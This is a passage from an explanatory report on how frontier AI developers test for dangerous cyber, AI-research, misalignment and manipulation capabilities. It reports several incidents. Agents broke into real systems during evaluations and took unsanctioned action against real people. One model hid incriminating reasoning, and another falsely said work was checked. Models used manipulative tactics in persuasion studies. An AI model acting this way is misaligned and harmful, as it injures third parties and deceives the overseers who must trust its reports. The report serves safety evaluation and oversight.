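A real attack also consists of many steps, and a model has to recover when one of them fails. Testers measure whether a model can do this with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built several. An earlier one, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company, and a person needs about 20 hours to complete the attack. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*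 reports that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average.

Ranges usually have no defenders. AISI noted that its earlier ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore declined to conclude from Mythos Preview's success that the model could break into a well-defended company.

In the most demanding tests, a model tries to attack real, fully protected products while experts supervise. These tests come closest to the wording of the Critical threshold, but they are slow, cover few targets, and require people who can tell whether an attack worked.

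Astra outperformed Sol on every kind of test for which both have published results:

| Test | What the model faced | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | 22 contained challenges on software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | Solved 10 | Solved 1 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | 226 challenges on real software and hardware | Solved 86 | Solved 34 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | 10 long attack scenarios | Solved 9 at least once | Solved 6 at least once |
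| Zero Energy (AISI) | A hardened simulated company network | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | Failed every run |

### The evidence for rating Astra Critical

OpenAI based its September 2026 rating of Astra partly on automated benchmarks. Astra's perfect ExploitBench score was weak evidence because contamination may have inflated it. A newer version of the benchmark, made from 20 recent flaws, was more informative. OpenAI reports that Astra discovered two zero-day flaws during testing and used them in an attack.

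The most direct evidence came from trials that OpenAI's security experts supervised. Astra received a goal, the target's source code and some common research tools. It had web access and could use up to 64 subagents, which are AI agents that work on parts of a task. The experts monitored the trials for safety and checked the results, but OpenAI did not let them suggest ideas or steer the research.

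One target was a widely used web browser. After 29 hours, Astra had developed an attack that got past the browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the released product. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the other trial, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the products' maintainers.

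The browser trial comes very close to meeting the threshold's requirement that the model work "without human intervention". However, Astra had stopped at a version of the browser that was easier to attack, and an expert had to notice this and set the harder goal. The expert contributed no hacking knowledge, so the trial is still strong evidence of Astra's hacking ability, though weaker evidence that it can recognise unaided when it has finished the job.

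Astra also improved on Sol in Irregular's outside tests, solving 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges (38%), compared with Sol's 34 (15%). Each success cost about a third as much as with Sol, assuming the same price per token for both models. Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

| FrontierCyber difficulty | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
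| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are predictions and appear to be rough, since both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. Seven Elite challenges are too few to show that Astra cannot solve tasks at that level. A model with a 30% chance of solving each one would fail all seven about 8% of the time.

### What counts as hardened

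Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This appears to contradict OpenAI's finding, because both of OpenAI's conditions for Critical refer to hardened systems.

Test conditions may explain some of the difference. Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet, while OpenAI gave Astra web access, its highest reasoning setting and many hours. Irregular had also switched off one of the browser's protective layers, so the flaw Astra found there would not have been enough to compromise an ordinary browser. In OpenAI's trial, Astra compromised the official release. One confirmed success is enough to show that a model has an ability, even if it failed elsewhere, because those failures may only mean that it needed more time or better tools.

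However, OpenAI's first condition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and two successes cannot establish that. The system card mentions a browser and an operating system as examples of the software OpenAI tested, but doesn't give the total number of targets or failures. Irregular's much larger set of challenges is better evidence about breadth, and Astra failed most of the Medium and Hard challenges and every Elite one.

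On a strict reading, the September evidence showed that Astra could defeat some hardened systems, but did not clearly show that it could defeat many. OpenAI's plain-language summary of the rating is also slightly looser than the threshold, because it describes a model that works "without a person guiding each step", which would allow occasional human help. The Critical rating was still reasonable, since treating Astra as only High would have meant trusting that the failures in Irregular's tests would continue when attackers had more time. But a company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have used the same results to argue against it.

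### The UK institute's hardest network

The December 2026 result from AISI is more relevant to the second condition, carrying out a complete attack given a broad goal. The institute's newest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

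AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The models received only an objective, namely to gain control of the company's research systems. AISI had not previously seen models on its ranges form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools in this way. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of runs and their cost:

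| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI released these two models less than three months apart, and the newer one took about a third as long. Its fastest run took just over five hours and cost an estimated $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

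The conditions limit what the result says about a real attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones:

- AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary user would not get the same behaviour.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack.
- A setup error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer computers.
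- One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these. A security team might notice an intruder during 15 hours of activity, and evasion is the one skill in which Irregular found almost no improvement from Sol to Astra. Because of the setup error, the runs do not show whether the models could have got in from outside.

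Other features may have made the network harder to attack than a typical company's. It had no staff who could make mistakes and no neglected old equipment. The institute also thought a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

AISI said the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. This seems right for the second condition, although the models started further inside than AISI intended. By then, the rating no longer applied to only one model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity when it launched them in November.

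### Why defensive value makes the gate harder to set

Very few people have a legitimate reason to ask for help making a biological weapon, so a developer can refuse most such requests without turning away many legitimate users. In cybersecurity, however, finding a flaw and showing that an attack on it works is ordinary defensive work. A maintainer needs that information to decide which of a hundred flaws to fix first, and an attacker can use the same information to break in.

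Frontier models can help defenders. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several of them to look for mistakes in the setup of a test version of the institute's research platform. The staff found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

Strict safeguards interfere with defensive security work. Under its standard restrictions, Astra completed only 2.4% of OpenAI's test requests to demonstrate that a flaw was exploitable, compared with 92% under the company's restricted-access programme for defenders. Holding back a model over biological-weapons risks mostly delays research, but doing so over cyberattack risks can also leave existing systems vulnerable for longer.

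Delaying one developer's model also does little if attackers have other models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months in AISI's 2025 cyber tests. AISI found a smaller gap in later tests, but cautioned that open models might not match the most recent jumps in ability. A release gate may therefore give defenders a head start of only a few months.

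Defenders may not be able to make full use of that time. In September, the NCSC's David Chismon warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A company that lets an AI agent change its live systems risks breaking them, a risk that attackers can ignore.

In early November, officials had seen many newly found flaws but no matching increase in attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Many of the attackers combined software that security professionals had written for defensive testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and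 none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

These attacks look much more like the danger OpenAI describes in its High threshold than the one in its Critical threshold, because AI is making familiar attacks faster and cheaper. A developer could control its most capable model perfectly and still have little effect on these attacks.

### When testing causes the harm

A realistic cyber test requires a model to attack something, whereas a chemical weapons test can consist of written questions. If the test environment isn't fully isolated, the model may attack a real system. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026.

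In one of these cases, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working on ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 29 July, a configuration mistake let OpenAI models reach the internet during one of Irregular's capture-the-flag tests. They broke into a real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise, according to the news site CyberScoop.

AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its July test. The institute tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to find out what they can do. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that AI agents using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It said that no harm resulted.

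Confusion about what was real might explain the Irregular case, but it is less convincing as an explanation for this one. In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which describes a replay of the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Testers therefore cannot rely on instructions alone to keep a model inside a test.

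After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks while it improved isolation, network controls and monitoring. When it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to outside organisations that run its riskier tests. After the Irregular incident, it said it would review how outside testers get internet access and when they must stop a test. OpenAI tested Astra on an updated version of ExploitGym that stays offline throughout each run.

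OpenAI also built a new test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, adding decoy systems that a model could attack instead of doing the assigned work. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but Astra may have recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

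Testing a model without internet access is safer but can understate the danger, since real attackers can use the web. OpenAI allowed web access in its browser and operating-system trials, under expert supervision. Such supervision is expensive, which limits a developer to a few of these trials for each model.

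## Tests for autonomy and automated AI research

Astra showed autonomy in the everyday sense when it worked for 29 hours in OpenAI's browser trial without anyone steering its research. Safety frameworks use the word for three different dangers. A model might do AI research without people, and so speed up the development of its successors. It might act and sustain itself without people, for instance by copying itself onto new computers and earning the money to pay for them. Or it might act against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging its assigned work.

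A model can be dangerous in one of these ways and harmless in the others. An obedient research assistant could still help a company build new models faster than its staff can check them. A model that sabotages research inside a company has no need to copy itself or earn money, because its developer already pays for its computers. The frameworks therefore treat the three differently:

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind |
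|---|---|---|---|
| Doing AI research without people | Threshold | High and Critical thresholds | Two critical levels |
| Acting and sustaining itself without people | No separate threshold | Research topic | No separate level |
| Acting against its developer's intentions | Threshold | Research topic | Lower tracked level |

OpenAI's separate governance framework puts all three under "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model in the top tier outperforms leading experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that nobody can rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

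Anthropic's 2023 policy had a trigger for self-replication, but the 2026 version has no separate threshold for it.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold covers research in any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now, Anthropic tests its models only on AI research, because they are probably strongest there and their abilities are easier to assess. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace its research staff or if AI progress accelerates dramatically.

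Replacement means that the models could do the work of all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, the models would have to do all their work for no more than $5 billion. The test is demanding, since a model that could replace nine out of ten researchers would still fail it.

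Dramatic acceleration means that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal pace. The company compares the new pace both with what it would otherwise expect and with the fastest pace it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend would lead to even faster progress.

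AI progress compounds, so doubling its pace squares a year's gain rather than doubling it. In Anthropic's example, a developer in a normal year trains its models with three times as much computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, which together have the same effect as a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the pace, the developer would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). An 18-fold gain would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace.

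Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers improve algorithms but do not make the developer's supply of chips grow faster. Doubling progress means making two normal years of gains, or 81-fold, in one year. If computing power still grows threefold that year, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years.

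Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments are equally important. If computing power stays the same, the rate of discovery then rises with the square root of the labour. Applying her model to Anthropic's example gives these results:

| Researchers' output | Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly gain overall | Pace of progress |
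|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3-fold | 9-fold | Normal |
| Doubled | 4.7-fold | 14-fold | 1.2 times normal |
| Nine times normal | 27-fold | 81-fold | Twice normal |

Doubling the researchers' output therefore speeds up progress by only about a fifth. The exact figures depend on labour and experiments being equally important, which nobody has established. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, estimates that output would at first need to increase by between four and nine times. She thinks it would have to keep rising after that, because the easiest improvements come first.

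### Thresholds and tests at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is AI that gives each researcher the equivalent of a mid-career research engineer as an assistant. This is much lower than Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires either an AI agent better than the best human research scientists, or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company where AI had doubled the pace of progress would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of the fivefold speedup required for Critical.

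One of Google DeepMind's two critical levels applies when developers have used a model to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. The framework does not define how much faster. A model reaches the other level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. Unlike Anthropic's replacement condition, which concerns the company's whole research staff, this level concerns individual teams.

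OpenAI's automated tests split AI research into tasks that a computer can grade. PostTrainBench asks a model to improve a smaller language model by training it further, and another test uses problems from data-science competitions. A debugging test in the Astra system card is closer to OpenAI's daily work because it uses 41 real bugs from the company's own research. Astra solved 32 of them (78.05%), which was still below the threshold for High.

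There are so few bugs that each one changes the score by more than two percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 88%. Even a high score doesn't show that a model can choose an experiment and notice that something is wrong, because somebody has already done both. A mid-career engineer has to do them without being told. OpenAI's models stayed below the High tier for self-improvement only until November, when OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra in it, according to EconoTimes.

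### METR's time horizon

Percentage scores on different tests are hard to compare, so METR measures a model by its 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure.

To calculate a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same ones, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If a model succeeds at 80% of tasks that take people one hour, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, its time horizon is four hours. Four hours is the time people need for the tasks, and the model may finish them in minutes. The model is not reliable on tasks of that length, because it fails half of them.

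In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase per year.

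The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anything from about 12 to 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

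Time horizons are less informative about work that is hard to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily train models on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but not on choosing a research direction, where the result may take months to appear. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, though from a lower level.

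A long time horizon is therefore reasonable evidence that a model can take over much of the engineering in AI research, but weaker evidence that it could replace Anthropic's research staff, who also have to decide which experiments to run.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest figure to find but among the least informative. In June 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. Even a very high share might not speed up research much if writing code was never the bottleneck.

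Anthropic has also looked at how the models do in ordinary work. When it released Mythos 5 in June, it examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version for mistakes that a competent researcher would not make. In 41 of them, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact. In one case, it told a user that a software release was healthy after looking for only one kind of error, and later undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. In 16 other uses, it said it had finished or checked work when it had not. Anthropic cited such failures as a significant reason for believing the model could not replace its researchers.

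The failures are good evidence that the model cannot fully replace researchers. They do not show how much it speeds up the researchers who use it, because someone who catches its mistakes may still finish much sooner. METR (2026) similarly criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before fully automating it. METR also gave little weight to Anthropic's staff survey on model use, partly because of its small sample, its wording, and earlier METR research showing that people answer such questions inaccurately. The same caution applies to more recent informal reports, cited by Cotra, in which Anthropic staff put their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

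The acceleration condition calls for evidence about the pace of progress itself, and METR collected some at Anthropic between August and October 2026. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed around fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results on one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results:

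| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

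Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration in progress to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. On the simplest reading, if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

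Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material. Readers have METR's judgement but little of the material behind it, and the published estimates alone are consistent with anything from a slight acceleration to almost a tripling.

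### How Anthropic's conclusion changed

Anthropic's account changed several times in 2026. In June, it said it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI. In its August risk report, it also concluded that it had not met the threshold, but said "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the August report that was even less certain than the public one. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less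 than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), bases the decision on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says that Anthropic does not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

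The two statements are compatible, because the threshold covers acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has observed. METR's tests of Mythos 5.2 are consistent with both. METR (2026) found the model substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The acceleration condition is an awkward fit for a release gate, because a developer can test one model's knowledge of virology before releasing it, but can see the pace of progress only across several models, most of which it may already be using.

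Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own work in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment.

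In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true if AI does much more of the work while improvements become harder to find, so that its help only keeps the pace steady. But the October report is stronger evidence about the pace than an interview remark because it used a measured trend.

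The evidence suggests that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, at least on tasks with clear answers, but it does not show whether the speed-up is above or below a factor of two. The evidence for a similar speed-up across the industry is weaker.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes how the acceleration could reinforce itself. Better models supply more research labour, which increases the total research effort, which in turn produces better models. He thinks a doubling without any obvious shortage of computing power rules out the strongest versions of the view that experiments would hold back progress. A shortage could still appear later, as faster researchers compete for the same chips. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

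### Why misalignment is not only a matter of ability

Anthropic's misalignment threshold covers capable AI systems that people rely on heavily and give wide access. It is based on what such systems could do "if directed toward this goal", whether deliberately or by accident, so a well-behaved model can cross it. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 and several earlier models to have crossed the threshold.

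Once a model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. The developer can argue mostly that weak models lack the ability, but as models improve, it also needs evidence that they lack the inclination. Anthropic makes both arguments in its August risk report. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all of their behaviour.

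If there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model has a serious tendency to sabotage, and a 1 in 10 chance that it would succeed if it tried, the overall risk is 1 in 1,000. If its successor would succeed half the time, the chance of a dangerous tendency must fall to 1 in 500 to keep the risk the same. A developer that measured only ability would see a fivefold increase in danger, but might miss it by measuring only tendencies.

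Access matters because a model can sabotage only what it can reach. In the near term, Anthropic is most concerned that systems used inside AI companies might influence how their successors are trained or alter the evidence about whether they are safe. When it released Mythos 5's underlying model to the public as Fable 5, it also had to consider whether the model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions within major governments. The model's abilities had not changed, but more people could now rely on it. OpenAI's exploratory tiers for loss of control describe only what a model can do, so wider access would not move it into a higher tier.

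A model's abilities and tendencies can also change in opposite directions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was better at keeping incriminating information out of its written reasoning. It seems less inclined than Sol to misbehave but better able to hide it, and there is no obvious way to combine the two results into one score.

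Anthropic raised its risk rating in September because incidents during cyber evaluations had made it less certain how its models behave, not because of the models' abilities. In June it had rated the risk of significant harm from misaligned actions by its models as very low. In September it rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low.

Tendencies are hard to measure because models may recognise a test and their worst behaviour may be very rare. A model that did something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks would more likely than not complete 54,000 tasks without doing it. If a company ran a million such tasks a day, the dangerous behaviour would occur about ten times a day.

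## Tests for manipulation and persuasion

A model can manipulate someone through conversation alone, without a laboratory or network access. Chatbots hold conversations all the time, and most attempts to change a person's mind are harmless or even welcome. Developers therefore have to define dangerous influence before they can test for it, and they have not agreed on a definition.

### Persuasion by reasons and manipulation

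Google DeepMind's researchers distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by method. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) uses "persuasion" as the general term for influencing what people believe or do. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves people free to weigh them. Manipulation deliberately gets around people's ability to reason, for example by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting the facts. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a Google DeepMind announcement, contrasts a model that gives someone the facts for a healthcare decision with one that uses fear to push them into a harmful choice.

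On this definition, manipulation does some harm even when it fails, because it disregards a person's right to think a decision through. Akbulut and colleagues call this process harm. Outcome harm occurs if the person acts against their own interests as a result. A chatbot that invents a deadline to sell a bad investment causes process harm to every customer, but outcome harm only to those who buy.

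OpenAI defines harmful manipulation more by its purpose. Its Frontier Governance Framework describes "the strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples. A network of fake accounts would fit this description even if its messages contained no false claims or threats. A single chatbot that frightens a patient out of treatment fits OpenAI's description less clearly than it fits the definition used by Google DeepMind's researchers.

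### How the companies came to differ

In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) rated persuasion by comparing a model's output with human work:

| Level | What the model's persuasive effect is comparable to |
|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article |
| Medium | A typical opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with an ordinary person |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | No human equivalent: the model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

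OpenAI was concerned that a model could produce highly persuasive content at almost no cost. There are obvious experiments for the lower persuasion levels, but it is hard to see how anyone would test the High level. It compares the model with a national political leader, and researchers cannot include one in an experiment.

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the persuasion category from its Preparedness Framework and moved the subject to other policies. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three: the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave; limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations into misuse, including influence operations. OpenAI did not tie any of these to a measurement of how persuasive a new model is.

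Google DeepMind added its threshold that September. In the current wording, from April 2026, a model reaches the critical level if its manipulative abilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and additional harm on a severe scale can reasonably be expected. The company warns that the threshold is exploratory and may change substantially.

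Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for manipulation, but other developers assess it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattack, and Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of critical risk.

### The case for waiting until after release

OpenAI's 2026 governance framework follows the European code in covering harmful manipulation but sets no tiers for it. The company estimates the severity and probability of harm for the framework's other three categories, but says its approach to manipulation is still at an early stage. It argues that system-wide measures, such as monitoring after release, suit many manipulation risks better than pre-release tests do.

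This argument is stronger for manipulation than for biological weapons. Advice on making a weapon is dangerous the first time the wrong person receives it, whereas an influence operation usually needs many messages and some time to work. A company that spots the operation in its second week can close the accounts and prevent most of the harm.

Akbulut and colleagues give two reasons for testing earlier. First, a model's behaviour is what a developer can reliably observe before release, and attempts at manipulation are worth reducing even if they fail. Second, they hoped the number of attempts would predict how often attempts succeed, though their results did not support this. Such a prediction would have let developers estimate the danger from transcripts, without recruiting volunteers for every model.

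### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Each study covered one subject (public policy, finance or health) in one country.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. They might rate a policy, divide an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, or choose between two dietary supplements. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

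- One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
- Another talked to a model with the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate. The researchers told this model not to deceive people or invent information.
- The third read a set of cards that argued for one side.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again and decided whether to act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told them so at the end.

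| Subject | Where the model had more effect than the cards | Where the researchers found no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Strengthening views, reversing views, petition signing | Donations |
| Finance | Strengthening views, reversing views, investing the bonus | Asking to see a financial adviser |
| Health | Reversing views, but only with instructions to manipulate | Paying for a trial of the supplement, asking to see a health adviser |

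On health topics, the model without those instructions did worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing views. The cards may have been unusually convincing there because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group.

The researchers also used an AI judge to look for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency, in the policy conversations. The model used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% even without such instructions.

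Increasing the number of manipulative replies more than threefold made no detectable difference to how many people changed their minds about policy. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change, while maligning other groups was associated with more. These correlations don't show which tactics work, because a model may appeal to fear when it is already failing to persuade someone.

If manipulative tactics add so little, much of the influence in these studies may have been ordinary persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues allow for this by calling their measure "persuasive efficacy". The experiments are therefore better evidence of how much the model can influence people than of how much of that influence comes from manipulation.

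Google used a smaller version of the experiment as the release test for Gemini 3 Pro. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in the UK, in which 421 talked to a model instructed to persuade them and 189 read cards. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures. It used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google found no significant difference in how well the two models changed minds. Google concluded that the results were not near the alert threshold.

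The report's text gives no figure for that threshold, so readers cannot tell how close the model came to it. The comparison with the older model also offers limited reassurance, because a study of this size could easily miss a real increase in persuasiveness. If 400 people talked to each model, and 30% changed their minds with one and 35% with the other, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about minus 1.5 to plus 11.5 percentage points. The choice of country matters too, since Akbulut and colleagues found that results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

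### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger baseline than cards, comparing AI models with skilled people who had strong incentives to win. Researchers at AISI and several British and American universities ran the four experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

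| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
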